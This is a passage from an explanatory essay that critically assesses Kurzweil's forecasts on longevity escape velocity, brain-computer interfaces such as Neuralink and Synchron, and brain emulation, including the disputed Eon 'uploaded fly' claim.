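Kurzweil supports these dates by claiming that medicine already gives people back about four months for every year they live, so it needs to advance only three times as fast. *AI generates youth* (2026), an anonymous blog post about his June talk, puts the figure at five months. The accounts of his talks include no calculation for either number, and both are lower than the six months he claimed in 2001.

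The closest statistical match to longevity escape velocity is the long-run rise in life expectancy in the world's healthiest countries. Bostrom (2005), in *Recent Developments in the Ethics, Science, and Politics of Life-Extension*, noted that life expectancy in the leading country had risen by three months a year for 150 years. However, this is life expectancy at birth, and much of the rise came from preventing the deaths of infants and children, which does not lengthen the life of someone who is already sixty.

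The American figures are much lower. From 1990 to 2025, life expectancy at birth rose from 75.3 to 79.0 years, or 1.3 months a year. Remaining life expectancy at 65 rose from 17.1 to 19.5 years, or 0.8 months a year. Americans of that age lose about nine months of remaining life expectancy with each year they age, so medicine would have to improve roughly eleven times as fast as it did over that period for them to reach escape velocity. If medicine added four months a year to everyone's life expectancy, men of 90 would already be at escape velocity, because they lose only 3.7 months a year.

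Kurzweil might be counting discoveries that have not yet reached patients, which would not show up in death rates. His figure would then also be a forecast, and it could not serve as evidence for the later forecasts. Social Security's actuaries, who estimate how long people will draw pensions, assume that all future medical progress will add only 0.8 years to the life of an average person who turned 65 in 2026.

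Progress may even be slowing down. In *Implausibility of radical life extension in humans in the twenty-first century* (Nature Aging, 2024), the epidemiologist S. Jay Olshansky and colleagues examined death records from 1990 to 2019 for eight countries with very long-lived populations (Australia, France, Italy, Japan, South Korea, Spain, Sweden and Switzerland), along with Hong Kong and the United States. Life expectancy in the eight countries and Hong Kong rose by an average of 6.5 years, according to the Ukrainian news site 24tv.ua's *Футуролог каже, що вже скоро тривалість життя зростатиме швидше, ніж ми старіємо*. That is 2.7 months a year, but the gains mostly shrank over the period. Olshansky's team concluded that no more than 15 per cent of women and 5 per cent of men are likely to reach 100, according to the summary in sportärztezeitung's *Lebensverlängerung im 21. Jahrhundert*.

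Olshansky and colleagues defined "radical" life extension as a gain of 0.3 years, or 3.6 months, per year. They thought it implausible that even the longest-lived countries would sustain this rate this century. Kurzweil treats a faster rate, four months per year, as already happening.

Gains in life expectancy have slowed because rich countries have few early deaths left to prevent, and preventing a later death adds fewer years. Saving a baby may add eighty years of life, while saving a man of 85 adds about six, because something else soon kills him. If nobody in the United States died before 60, life expectancy at birth would see a one-time gain of only 6.0 years for men and 3.7 for women. Olshansky told TIME (2024) that in 1990 he and his colleagues predicted a slowdown early in the new century.

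In November 2026 he told Popular Mechanics that escape velocity was "voodoo demography". He does not oppose the research behind it, however. He believes that slowing biological ageing could postpone disease and keep people healthy for longer, which he considers worthwhile whether or not Kurzweil is right.

### Treating ageing itself

Advocates of life extension accept much of this record but deny that it predicts the future. Fight Aging!'s *Progress Isn't Fast Enough, But Betting Against Radical Life Extension this Century* replied to the 2024 study that past medicine treated the symptoms of ageing one disease at a time. A biotechnology industry that treats the causes should do better, it argued, though hardly any of its treatments have reached patients. Blagosklonny (2021), in *No limit to maximal lifespan in humans*, argued that the apparent ceiling of around 122 years, the age of the oldest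 person on record, does not reveal a fixed limit, because diet, drugs and genetic changes lengthen the maximum lifespan of animals and nobody has yet used such treatments in humans.

This is a fair reply to anyone who treats the slowdown as a law of nature. It is weaker against Olshansky, whose conclusion explicitly makes an exception for treatments that markedly slow ageing. He and his critics agree that today's medicine will not produce escape velocity and that new treatments would be needed. They disagree about whether those treatments will work well enough, which only testing in people can show.

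The most ambitious approach is partial reprogramming. As cells age, they change which of their genes they use. A few proteins that are active in embryos can reset much of this pattern, and a full reset turns an adult cell into a stem cell. Partial reprogramming stops early, in the hope that a nerve cell, for example, will become younger but remain a nerve cell. *Why We Can Thrive past Seventy‐Five* notes that the technique has extended the remaining lifespan of aged animals.

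A human trial that began in 2026 is testing whether reprogramming can restore damaged cells of the optic nerve, according to the Greek news site Newsbomb's *Μπορεί οι σημερινοί κάτω των 50 να ζήσουν πολύ περισσότερο*. Its main purpose is to check safety. Even complete success would rejuvenate cells in only one small part of the body. Treating every organ would be far harder, since a cell reprogrammed too far can lose its identity and form a tumour. *Self‐Giving and Reflections on Life Extension*, whose authors include a specialist in cancer cell biology, doubts that reprogramming or any other prominent proposal could let people live as long as they like without serious side effects.

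Older approaches have produced little in humans so far. Researchers are studying the diabetes drug metformin and the immune suppressant rapamycin, but nobody has shown that either lengthens the lives of healthy people. In the randomised CALERIE trial, volunteers ate less for two years. One DNA-based marker suggested that they had aged 2 to 3 per cent more slowly, while two others showed no significant improvement. If the favourable marker is accurate, the volunteers avoided two or three weeks of ageing, whereas escape velocity would have required them to avoid the whole two years.

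Medicine has done much better against particular diseases. In a 2025 trial of a stem-cell treatment for type 1 diabetes, 10 of the 12 patients who received the full dose no longer needed insulin injections a year later, although they had to take drugs to suppress their immune systems. AI has begun to help as well. In 2025 Insilico Medicine reported a 12-week trial, in 71 patients, of rentosertib, a drug for lung scarring that it developed with AI. On average, patients on the highest dose could breathe out 98 millilitres more air than at the start, while those on a placebo could breathe out 20 millilitres less. These results are encouraging, but treating scarred lungs does not slow ageing in the rest of the body.

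Andrew Steele (2026), in *Why we've already cured ageing (if you're under 50)*, is nevertheless hopeful for people who are now middle-aged or younger, because they have decades to benefit from a first breakthrough and then from later ones. He concedes that living forever would be very hard, since accidents would kill people long before the universe ended even if doctors had cured every disease. Newsbomb points out that the age of 50 has no scientific basis as a cut-off and that no clinical data support the prediction. Whatever the odds are, Steele's argument implies that they are better for younger people than for older ones.

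### How AI is supposed to speed things up

Kurzweil expects AI to speed up medical progress enough to reach longevity escape velocity. It would search billions of possible drugs for promising ones. Computer models of cells, organs and eventually whole bodies would predict what each drug does, which would make his simulated trials possible. Nanobots would come later.

His favourite example is the Covid-19 vaccine. According to ΤΑ ΝΕΑ, he says that developers created it in two days, after a computer had processed billions of mRNA sequences, and had it ready in ten months. The example shows how fast design can be, but two days is less than 1 per cent of ten months. Most of the rest went on testing and manufacture, so faster design could have saved two days at most.

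Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, took such delays into account in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, which shares its title with the later critical account of Kurzweil's ideas. He imagined millions of copies of an AI system that was more capable than a Nobel laureate and worked much faster than a person. He did not expect even these to solve biology's problems in a few months, because cells grow and animals age at their own pace, some of the necessary data do not exist yet, and regulators require trials on people.

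He did expect it to speed up discovery at least tenfold, so that 50 to 100 years of progress would fit into 5 to 10. He argued that a small number of methods, such as gene editing, drive most progress in biology and that skilled people could often have found them sooner. Biologists had known about the bacterial defence system behind CRISPR gene editing for some 25 years before anyone used it to edit genes. He thought trials are slow largely because most drugs work only slightly, so researchers need many patients and a lot of time to detect the effect, and that a drug that worked very well would get through faster.

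Amodei suggested that the human lifespan might double to about 150 years in this period. He thought this would continue a trend, because life expectancy nearly doubled during the twentieth century. He also thought escape velocity might follow, although he said there was no guarantee that biology allows it. The trend supports his projection less than it appears to, because much of the earlier doubling came from fewer children dying. Life expectancy at 65 rose by only 6.8 years between 1940 and 2025. At that pace, a century would add eight of the roughly seventy years needed for a lifespan of 150.

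Still, gaining eight years of life expectancy in a decade, or 0.8 years per year, would be just enough for escape velocity at 65. Speeding up the slower pace since 1990 tenfold would fall slightly short. If Amodei's factor of ten is right, AI could bring medicine to about the required speed for as long as the burst of progress lasted. This assumes that ten times as much discovery produces ten times as many extra years. Olshansky's findings suggest that it would produce fewer, because each additional year of life expectancy requires a larger cut in death rates than the one before.

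Amodei also cited drugs that lengthen the maximum lifespan of rats by 25 to 50 per cent. De Grey's work gives a reason for caution about such results, at least for drugs that imitate a low-calorie diet. He argued on evolutionary grounds that such a diet extends life by about the same amount of time in long-lived species as in short-lived ones. A treatment that gave a rat an extra year might therefore give a person little more than a year, whereas a 50 per cent gain would be about forty years.

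### How long proof would take

Finally, Olshansky told Popular Mechanics that even if promising treatments appeared by 2029, confirming their long-term effect could take decades. To confirm that a drug adds twenty years of life, researchers would have to wait until people had lived those extra years. They would also have to compare people who took the drug with similar people who did not, and count deaths from all causes, because a person whom the drug saves from a heart attack may die of cancer soon afterwards.

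A large benefit would show up much earlier than that. Of 1,000 American men aged 60, about 65 die within five years. If a treatment gave them the death rates of men aged 40, only about 17 would die, and a trial with 1,000 men in each group would very probably detect the difference. Doctors would have good reason to prescribe the treatment well before anyone had lived an extra twenty years.

Those five years would not show whether the benefit lasts. The treatment might wear off after a decade, or it might protect the heart but not the brain. Half of men alive at 60 die by about 83. To see whether a treatment raises that age to 103, researchers would have to follow treated 60-year-old men for 43 years, so a trial that began in 2027 would finish in 2070.

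Simulated trials could not avoid this wait at first, because researchers could trust a simulation of the twentieth year of treatment only after checking it against people who had taken the treatment for twenty years. Kurzweil, who is 78, would have to judge whether escape velocity had arrived in 2032 from blood markers and death rates from the first years of treatment.

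## Connecting the brain to computers

Merger depends on a brain-computer interface far more capable than any that exists, though engineers can already do parts of what it requires. The interface would have to reach the neurons, record their signals and decode them. A computer outside the head would use the decoded signals to do some thinking. The interface would then write the result back into the brain, and the person would experience it as a thought.

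| Step | What exists in late 2026 | What merger would need |
|---|---|---|
| Reach the neurons | Electrodes in the cortex, on its surface or in a nearby blood vessel | Safe contact with millions or billions of neurons |
| Read them | Up to about a thousand electrodes per implant | Signals from much of the brain at once |
| Interpret the signals | Attempted movements and attempted speech | Thoughts of every kind |
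| Compute outside | Cloud computers and AI services | The same, with very short delays |
| Write back | Sounds, touch and flashes of light | Ideas, memories and reasoning |
| Experience it as thought | Cursor control that soon feels natural | Computed results that feel like one's own thinking |

Reading signals from a brain is easier than writing ideas into one because software can learn to read from examples. Researchers ask a paralysed person to try to move a hand, record which neurons fire, and repeat this until a program recognises the pattern. To write an idea into a brain, they would have to know which neurons represent it in that person, and nobody knows how to find this out.

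Experiments in sending messages between brains show that writing information to the brain is still basic. *Human Brain/Cloud Interface* (Martins, Angelica and colleagues, 2019) describes one in which the sender imagined moving either the hands or the feet, to stand for 1 or 0. Electrodes on the scalp detected which, and a magnetic coil over the receiver's visual cortex either produced a flash in their vision or did not. In a later experiment, two senders told a third person whether to turn a block in a game like Tetris, and five groups averaged 81 per cent accuracy. *TechnoBrainBodies-in-Cultures* mentions doubts about whether the early data on brain-to-brain transfer are valid. Even if they are, the receivers saw a flash and had to know what it meant, as with a signal lamp.

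Distance also limits where the computing can happen. According to Martins and colleagues, a signal takes 90 milliseconds to go from New York to London and back. The fastest neurons could fire about 70 times in that time. A distant data centre could answer a question with that delay, but it could not keep up with the rapid signalling between neighbouring neurons, so some of the computing would have to happen close to the head.

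### A detailed nanobot design

*Human Brain/Cloud Interface* contains the most detailed design for the kind of link Kurzweil predicts, and its authors include a member of his company, Kurzweil Technologies. Doctors would inject three types of robots into the bloodstream, which would carry them to the capillaries of the brain. The robots would then cross the blood-brain barrier, the lining that keeps most substances in the blood out of brain tissue, and enter cells.

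| Robot | Number | Where it sits | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Endoneurobot | 86 billion | Inside each neuron, where its output fibre begins | Detects the neuron's impulses and collects data from its synapses |
| Synaptobot | 24 to 242 trillion | Beside the synapses, the junctions between neurons | Records the timing and strength of arriving signals, and changes in the synapse's shape |
| Gliabot | 85 billion | Inside glial cells, which support the neurons | Monitors these cells and helps to relay data |

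Synaptobots are too small to travel far by themselves, so a trillion larger robots would each make about ten trips, carrying 24 at a time. A network of optical fibres inside the brain would take the data to transmitters in or near the skull, which would send it to a supercomputer connected to the cloud.

The design has to handle about 5.5 × 10¹⁶ bits per second. A bit is the information in a choice between two equally likely options. The figure comes from three quantities:

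2.42 × 10¹⁴ synapses × about 18 signals per second × about 13 bits per signal

The brain's data rate is far from settled. Besides their own estimate, Martins and colleagues cite others ranging from 1.5 × 10¹¹ to 3.2 × 10²⁹ bits per second, so the highest is about two billion billion times the lowest. If their own estimate is right, transmitting everything from one brain would take about 345 undersea cables like MAREA, which carries 160 trillion bits per second across the Atlantic. They propose sending only the data relevant to a particular use, which would reduce the traffic, but a computer could select the relevant signals only if it could already interpret them.

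The brain also has limited room for nanorobots. Martins and colleagues take 1 to 10 per cent of an organ's volume as the safe limit. With one synaptobot for every synapse, the synaptobots would fill about 9 per cent of the brain, and the 30 cubic centimetres of optical fibre would bring the total to about 11 per cent. If each synaptobot monitored ten synapses, the total would drop to about 3 per cent. The synaptobots would also have to fit through nerve fibres. At the three places the paper cites, 10 to 30 per cent of these fibres are less than half a micrometre wide, while a cube-shaped synaptobot would measure about 0.8 micrometres on each side.

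Nobody has built any of these robots, the fibre network or the "nanofactory" that would make them out of diamond-like material. The paper's pictures are artists' impressions, captioned as not showing actual designs. Most of the engineering detail is about monitoring the brain, and much less is about how the robots would put a thought into it. In 2019 Martins and colleagues thought such an interface was conceivable within 20 to 30 years, or between 2039 and 2049. Even these enthusiasts put it later than Kurzweil, who expects the first links in the 2030s.

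### Implants in patients

Neuralink makes the best-known brain implant. Elon Musk founded the company in 2016, partly because he believed that merging with machines would protect people from AI. The implant sits in the skull, and a surgical robot inserts its 1,024 electrodes into the cortex on flexible threads. Engadget's *Neuralink receives FDA approval for 'pivotal' brain implant trial in ALS patients* (2026) reports that Neuralink said in November 2026 that more than 30 people had taken part in its trials. American regulators had just allowed the company to start a pivotal trial, a late-stage test of safety and effectiveness, in people with ALS, a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling the muscles.

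Neuralink measures performance in bits per second. In the usual test, the user clicks on targets in a grid. A correct choice among 1,000 squares conveys log₂ 1,000, or about 10 bits, so 10 bits per second means about one correct click a second. People using an ordinary mouse average 8 to 10 bits per second, and several patients have matched them, according to company figures collected in Tesla Mag's *Neuralink* (2026). Some patients have also typed up to 40 words a minute by imagining finger movements. That is only about 3 bits per second, because English letters are predictable enough to carry only about one bit each.

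Academic speech implants have produced faster text. Space Daily's *A brain-computer interface has, for the first time, restored fluent everyday speech* (2026) reported that Casey Harrell, who has ALS, can talk through his implant for twelve hours at a stretch. The implant comes from the BrainGate clinical trial and has 256 electrodes in the part of the cortex that controls speech. Nicholas Card and colleagues, who work with Harrell, reported in 2025 that he had averaged 56 words a minute over nearly two years of use, about a third of the speed of ordinary conversation. The system decodes the commands he sends to his speech muscles when he tries to talk, not his thoughts in general.

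Surgeons implant Synchron's Stentrode without opening the skull, by passing it through a blood vessel until it rests beside the motor cortex. It has only 16 electrodes, and because they stay inside the vessel they pick up the blurred activity of many neurons, which is enough for clicks and simple selections. Tech Times' *Synchron Brain Implant Targets 2026 Pivotal Trial for First FDA-Approved BCI* (2026) reported in June that Synchron had raised $200 million and was preparing its own pivotal trial. In November, Neuralink announced its trial as the first of its kind in the United States, which suggests that Synchron's had not yet begun.

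| Device | Patients | Electrodes | Reported performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuralink | More than 30 | 1,024 | About 8 to 10 bits per second with a cursor; up to 40 words a minute |
| Harrell's speech implant | 1 | 256 | About 56 words a minute |
| Synchron Stentrode | About 10 in early trials | 16 | Clicks and simple selections |

All three devices mainly read signals from the brain. The most successful device for sending signals the other way is the cochlear implant, which has given hearing to more than a million people by stimulating the auditory nerve. Electrodes in the brain itself can calm some epileptic seizures, reduce the tremor of Parkinson's disease and produce a sense of touch. In a 2021 experiment, a paralysed man using a robotic arm completed tasks in about half the time when he could feel what the arm was touching.

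A few projects combine the two directions. The German company CorTec says that one implant both stimulated a stroke patient's brain to help him recover movement and let him control a computer. Its chief executive said he knew of no earlier case, according to *Brain-computer interfaces are here but long road ahead* (Alexander, 2026). Neuralink's planned vision implant, Blindsight, would write images into the brain. In January 2026 it still awaited regulatory approval, and Musk expected the first images to be low-resolution, according to LatestLY's *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Reaches 21 Global Trial Participants* (2026).

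How long implants last matters to anyone who hopes to live for centuries with one. Brain tissue often reacts against electrodes, and signals then fade. Electrode threads pulled back from the brain of Neuralink's first patient, Noland Arbaugh, soon after his operation in January 2024. The company changed its methods and says signals were better in 18 of the next 20 patients. It also reports no serious harm from the device, though none of its patients has had an implant for three years.

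Neuralink is trying to make its operation easier and gentler. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *Elon Musk*, Musk wrote at the end of 2025 that surgery would become almost entirely automated in 2026 and that the threads would pass through the brain's protective membrane, so surgeons would not need to remove any of it. In November 2026, the company received a patent for an interface that would not require pushing wires into the cortex. According to Inside BCI's *Neuralink is granted a US patent on a brain interface* (2026), technicians would grow neurons outside the body and lay them on the cortex, and the neurons would then grow into the brain. Electrodes or a camera could read their activity, and light could stimulate them. The patent does not show that this works in people.

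These devices are far from a whole-brain link. If each of Neuralink's electrodes followed one neuron, together they would cover one in every 84 million of the brain's neurons. Covering them all would require doubling the number of neurons covered 26 times. Ian Stevenson and Konrad Kording found in 2011 that the number of neurons researchers could record at once had doubled about every seven years since the 1950s. At that pace, 26 doublings would take about 180 years. To finish by the end of the 2030s, engineers would have to double the number every six months. A link to one neuron in a thousand would still need 16 doublings.

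Kurzweil would reply that nanobots will start a new, faster trend, as integrated circuits did after separate transistors. But engineers could measure the speed of a new kind of chip as soon as they built one, whereas no working brain nanobot exists, so there is no trend to measure.

### Interfaces without brain surgery

Healthy people are unlikely to accept brain surgery for faster computing, so some companies are looking for less invasive methods. Merge Labs, whose founders include OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman, announced a $252 million seed round in January 2026. It plans to use molecules instead of electrodes to connect to neurons, and ultrasound to carry information through the tissue.

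Ultrasound can already reveal brain activity by detecting changes in blood flow. But blood flow responds a second or more after neurons fire, far too late to follow individual signals. Molecules inside or beside the neurons might respond faster and more precisely. Mikhail Shapiro, another founder, has engineered cells to make tiny gas-filled protein shells that show up on ultrasound. To use these shells in a person, doctors would have to deliver the genes for them to brain cells, so the method could carry serious medical risks even if it avoided surgery. When it launched, Merge Labs had a research programme but no working product.

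Subsense, a much smaller company with $27 million, took on Kurzweil as an adviser in September 2026. Oreskovic (2026) reported in *AI visionary Ray Kurzweil is joining a Silicon Valley startup* that users would inhale charged nanoparticles through the nose. Magnetic coils in a cap would then use the particles to stimulate neurons or read their activity. The company is testing parts of the system, some in mice, and the cap it exhibited was a non-working mock-up.

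There is some evidence for the principle. Martins and colleagues note that researchers have influenced activity deep in the brains of mice using particles that turn magnetic fields into electric ones. They also note that at least 90 per cent of particles injected into a vein end up in other organs, and that some kinds damage the brain systems that use dopamine and serotonin. Inhaling the particles might avoid the first problem but not the second.

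Subsense's particles are much simpler than Kurzweil's nanobots. They carry no computer, cannot steer themselves and do not repair cells. If the company succeeds, it will show that an interface can work without surgery, but engineers will still have to connect it to huge numbers of individual neurons.

### Whether thought is the bottleneck

At the Subsense event, Kurzweil said smartphones slow people's access to AI. Many supporters of brain interfaces share this view. They believe people think faster than they can type or speak, so a direct connection would let them express many more of their thoughts.

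Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister, neuroscientists at the California Institute of Technology, challenged this in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2025). They estimated that people process around 10 bits of information per second in tasks such as typing, playing video games, solving Rubik's cubes and memorising cards. A fast typist, for example, types 120 words a minute, or about ten characters a second, and each character carries about one bit. The senses take in roughly a billion bits per second, so the brain already has a very fast input and uses only a tiny part of it to decide what to do.

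*More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (Jiang, 2026) explains that the estimate measures how quickly a person makes choices that affect the result, and excludes the enormous amount of neural activity that carries those choices out. In typing, for example, pressing a different key counts as information because it changes the text, but pressing the same key harder does not, even though the brain and muscles have done something different.

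What a faster channel adds depends on how much time people spend expressing their thoughts. Let p be the share of time that goes on expression, and let the new channel be s times as fast. If people form each thought before they express it, the whole process speeds up by a factor of

1/((1 − p) + p/s)

| Share of time spent on expression | Gain from a channel 10 times as fast | Gain from an instant channel |
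|---|---|---|
| 10 per cent | 1.1 times | 1.1 times |
| 50 per cent | 1.8 times | 2 times |
| 90 per cent | 5.3 times | 10 times |
| 99 per cent | 9.2 times | 100 times |

A paralysed person who can think at 10 bits per second but communicate at only 1 spends 90 per cent of the time expressing thoughts, and a faster channel could let them communicate up to ten times faster. A healthy typist who is already near 10 bits per second has much less to gain. If the typist composes each phrase while typing the one before, and thinking is the slower step, a faster channel would add nothing. An instant channel could make someone a million times faster only if forming thoughts took less than a millionth of their time.

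The amount of data a brain implant records is a poor measure of how fast its user thinks. Neuralink's device samples 1,024 electrodes about 20,000 times a second at 10 bits per sample, or roughly 200 million bits per second, but it extracts only about 10 bits per second of useful cursor control. More electrodes would make the decoding more accurate and reliable, as Jiang says, but they would not make the user decide faster where to click.

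There are good objections to Zheng and Meister's estimate. Britton Sauerbrei and Andrew Pruszynski replied in 2025 that the brain works at more than 10 bits per second, because skilled movement requires continuous, precise control that the estimate leaves out. A pianist or a surgeon might therefore gain more from a richer connection to a machine than a typist would. The estimate also depends on how the information in each letter is measured. If every letter were equally likely, each would carry 4.7 bits instead of one, and the typist's score would rise to 47 bits per second. But this roughly fivefold increase is tiny compared with the millionfold gain Kurzweil predicts.

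A more serious difficulty is that all the measurements come from people acting through their bodies, so they cannot rule out much faster inner thought that never reaches the hands or mouth. Jiang accepts that the speed of such thought is still unknown but doubts that it is thousands of times faster than the measured rates, since brains evolved to control bodies and brain rhythms have stayed similar in mammals of very different sizes. These reasons are suggestive, but only experiments could settle the question.

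People also choose which thoughts to express. A word may be active in someone's brain because they are about to say it, have just read it or have decided against saying it. This is partly why existing speech implants focus on attempted speech. As Jiang points out, an interface that read more of the mind would collect more candidate thoughts, and the person would still have to confirm which ones to send. In Kurzweil's version, people could not tell whether a thought began in the brain or in the cloud, so they would have trouble doing this.

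Kurzweil could answer that merger adds capacity rather than speeding up the existing brain. The cloud would do most of the thinking, so the brain's slowness would matter less. But then the brain would contribute perhaps 10 bits per second to a vastly faster process. The person could choose goals and approve results, much as people do when they instruct AI systems today. Unless the cloud computation felt like their own thinking and followed their wishes, this would be closer to deference than to merger.

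### Patients and healthy people

Brain-computer interfaces have restored lost abilities, enabling paralysed people to use computers and people who could not speak to hold conversations. According to Neuralink, users begin by trying to move a hand, but within minutes they stop thinking about the movement and the cursor goes where they want. This is evidence for one small part of Kurzweil's scenario, that a machine can respond to the mind as directly as a limb does.

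No implant has made a healthy person more intelligent. Martins and colleagues suggest that one might, but in the experiments they cite, no computer supplied skills or thinking. In a brain-scanning experiment in "instant learning", participants became better at a visual task by learning to produce a particular pattern of activity in their own brains, though the training took several days. In other experiments, magnetic stimulation that briefly disrupted part of the brain seemed to give about 40 per cent of participants new skills such as drawing.

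Physical skills would be especially hard to upload. A pattern copied from a pianist's cortex would have to suit the recipient's hands, muscles, hearing and habits of correcting mistakes, so Jiang expects interfaces to speed up practice but not replace it. He leaves open whether an interface could write facts or abstract ideas directly into the brain.

Any gain in lifespan would have to come from medical repair, and Martins and colleagues hope their robots would also repair cells and cure most of the roughly 400 known brain disorders. The patients in Neuralink's new trial may regain the ability to write to their families, but their ALS will continue to destroy the nerve cells that control their muscles, including the muscles they need to breathe.

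## Uploading and whether the person survives it

Unlike an implant, uploading would free the mind from an ageing or diseased body. It would save a life only if scientists could reproduce a working brain and the person who came out of the procedure were the same one who went in.

### Scanning a brain or replacing it piece by piece

The more direct route is to scan a preserved brain and rebuild it in software. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, describe the steps, parts of which researchers already carry out on small animals:

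1. While the animal is alive, researchers record the activity of its neurons and stimulate some of them to see how others respond.
2. After death, they fix the brain chemically to preserve its structure and cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick.
3. They photograph the slices, usually with electron microscopes.
4. Software traces each neuron from slice to slice, and people correct its mistakes. This produces a connectome, a map of the neurons and the connections between them.
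5. Programmers turn the map into a working model and use the recordings to set how each neuron behaves.
6. They connect the model to a simulated or robotic body, so that it can sense and act.

The slicing destroys the brain, so it would kill anyone who had it done while alive. In *Mind Uploading* (2014), the philosopher David Chalmers notes that people can already have their brains frozen soon after death and leave instructions for a later upload. Nobody knows whether freezing preserves enough information.

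In *Mind Children*, Moravec describes an upload during which the patient stays awake. A robot surgeon opens the skull under local anaesthetic, measures a thin layer of brain tissue and writes a program to imitate it, adjusting the program until its signals match those of the neurons. The patient can press a button to put the program temporarily in charge. If nothing feels different, the surgeon makes the switch permanent, removes the tissue and starts on the next layer. When the skull is empty, the surgeon disconnects the old body, which dies, and connects the simulated mind to a new one. Chalmers describes a finer version, in which tiny robots each attach to a single neuron, learn to imitate it and then replace it. These robots would need abilities beyond even those of the nanobots that Kurzweil wants for merger.

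Either procedure would lengthen life in the same ways. An emulation could move to a new machine whenever the old one wore out, technicians could correct its faults, and it could have backups. If three copies sat in different places, each with a 1 per cent chance of destruction in any year, and technicians replaced any lost copy, all three would be destroyed in the same year about once in a million years. Real copies would be less safe, because a software fault, a war or the storage company's bankruptcy could destroy them together.

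An exact emulation of an old brain would have the same defects. A patient with advanced dementia has already lost many of the connections that held memories, and a copy would lack them too. Uploading would work best for people with still-healthy brains, but they would also lose the most if it failed.

### How far emulation has come

Zanichelli and colleagues distinguish emulation from simulation. A simulation only has to produce the same outputs as the original, while an emulation has to produce them through the same internal causes, at some chosen level of detail. Their example is a language model trained on a person's diary. It could imitate the writer's style, but if asked about a childhood event the diary never mentions, it would probably invent an answer. An emulation would remember the event or report that it could not. Kurzweil's digital twins would be simulations in this sense.

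The table uses Zanichelli and colleagues' figures for four species. The mouse and human costs are budgets from a summary of their findings, *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025), divided here by the number of neurons.

| Species | Neurons | Mapped | Recorded at once | Behaviour reproduced | Cost of a complete map |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | 300 | All, in several worms | About half | Crawling towards a chemical | About $5 million for the first |
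| Fruit fly | About 140,000 | All, in a female brain and a male nervous system | Most of the brain, but not every neuron | Circuit responses in feeding and grooming | 33 person-years of checking for the female brain |
| Mouse | About 70 million | 1 cubic millimetre, 0.2 per cent of the brain | About 1 million | None with a whole-brain model | $1 billion, if a neuron costs $14 |
| Human | 86 billion | 1 cubic millimetre, 0.00007 per cent of the brain | About 100 with one probe | One eye reflex, in a model of the cerebellum | $100 billion, if a neuron costs $1.20 |

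Biologists published the wiring of the roundworm C. elegans in 1986, but forty years later nobody has emulated the worm. The Carboncopies Foundation, which promotes brain emulation, says that no validated working model of any brain exists, even for animals with a few hundred neurons. BAAIWorm, one of the most complete attempts, models 136 of the worm's neurons along with its muscles and surroundings. It reproduces the worm's zigzag crawl but not yet the rest of its behaviour.

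The wiring map leaves out much of the signalling between the worm's neurons. In one experiment that Zanichelli and colleagues report, researchers stimulated neurons in the worm's head and measured how signals spread between 23,433 pairs. The signals often differed from what the map predicted, because neurons also release chemicals that act outside the mapped connections. Up to 40 or 50 per cent of the connections can also differ between two worms of the same age and sex. A model built from several worms might therefore crawl convincingly without matching any one of them. Such a model could still be useful to a biologist, but not to someone who hoped to survive as an upload.

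Results from the fly have been more encouraging. In 2024 Philip Shiu and colleagues modelled more than 127,000 neurons of the adult fly's brain, using the number of connections between each pair to set how strongly one affects the other. The model was right in 91 per cent of 164 comparisons with experiments, mostly on feeding and grooming. This is good evidence that we can learn much about function from wiring alone. But the model leaves out most of the brain's chemical signalling, and its neurons do not fire until stimulated. According to a website summary of the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, faithful emulations of brains with under a million neurons are increasingly plausible, perhaps within the decade, for a few hundred million dollars at most.

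Mammals are much harder because researchers cannot record most of their neurons. Microscopes can pick out single cells only in the outer 1 to 1.5 millimetres of a mouse's brain. Scientists would have to work out how the deeper neurons behave from their structure, which they cannot yet do reliably even in worms. In 2025 the Allen Institute's *One of world's most detailed virtual brain simulations* announced a simulation of the whole mouse cortex, but the simulated cortex was at rest and did not control a mouse's behaviour.

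In the human sample, software found about 16,000 cells, and experts needed more than 3.5 hours to correct each neuron. At that speed, checking a whole human brain would take about 150 million working years. Schons's *Building Brains on a Computer* cites a 2023 estimate that imaging a mouse brain would cost $200 million to $300 million and human proofreading another $7 billion to $21 billion. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, newer software makes so few errors that proofreading now costs about as much as imaging. If that holds for a whole mouse brain, mapping it would cost well under a billion dollars.

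The cost of mapping each neuron fell from about $16,500 for the first worm map to about $100 in recent work on zebrafish larvae, halving roughly every five years. At that pace, mapping a human brain would fit within a $100 billion budget around 2060. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* projects a cost of about $1 per neuron by 2030, which would meet that budget three decades sooner but require the cost to halve every nine months. Kurzweil's 2005 forecast that uploading technology would be ready by 2040 falls between these dates. But human neurons are larger and more tangled than those of a young fish, and a finished map would be only a step towards an emulation.

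Computing power has come closer to what Kurzweil expected than the brain data has. A Chinese team has simulated a network of 86 billion neurons, as many as a human brain contains. The network had 47.8 trillion connections, less than a third of the number in the human neocortex alone. The team had to estimate the connections because no wiring map of the human brain exists.

### The "uploaded" fly

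In March 2026 Michael Andregg, chief executive of the start-up Eon Systems, announced on X, "We've uploaded a fruit fly." A video showed a virtual fly walking, grooming itself and eating, beside a display of flickering neurons. Millions of people saw the claim. The company's technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), was more modest and called the fly "still very much a work-in-progress".

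The company had joined Shiu's brain model to an existing simulation of a fly's body. According to *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet*, the program repeats four steps. First, an event such as contact with sugar activates sensory neurons in the brain model. The model then runs for 15 milliseconds of simulated time. Next, the program reads a few neurons the team picked by hand and turns their activity into a command, such as "walk forward" or "groom". Finally, the body carries out the command, which changes what the fly senses next.

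The software for the simulated fly's body could already make it walk and groom before anyone connected a brain model to it. In a real fly, about 15,000 neurons in the nerve cord turn the brain's commands into leg movements, and the program included none of them. *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* argues that a short list of rules, such as "if there is dust, groom", could replace the brain model and produce much the same video. The flickering display came mostly from a separate model of the fly's visual system, which had little influence on what the simulated fly did.

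Bing Wen Brunton, a biologist at the University of Washington, soon showed that lifelike walking proves little. The Transmitter's *'Digital sphinx' raises questions about connectome models* reported that her team made a virtual fly walk by connecting its body to a model of a worm's nervous system and training a network to translate between the two. Shiu, who now works at Eon, conceded to The Transmitter that the company's fly was "not a full blown copy" and said he might prefer to call it a digital twin or an embodied model.

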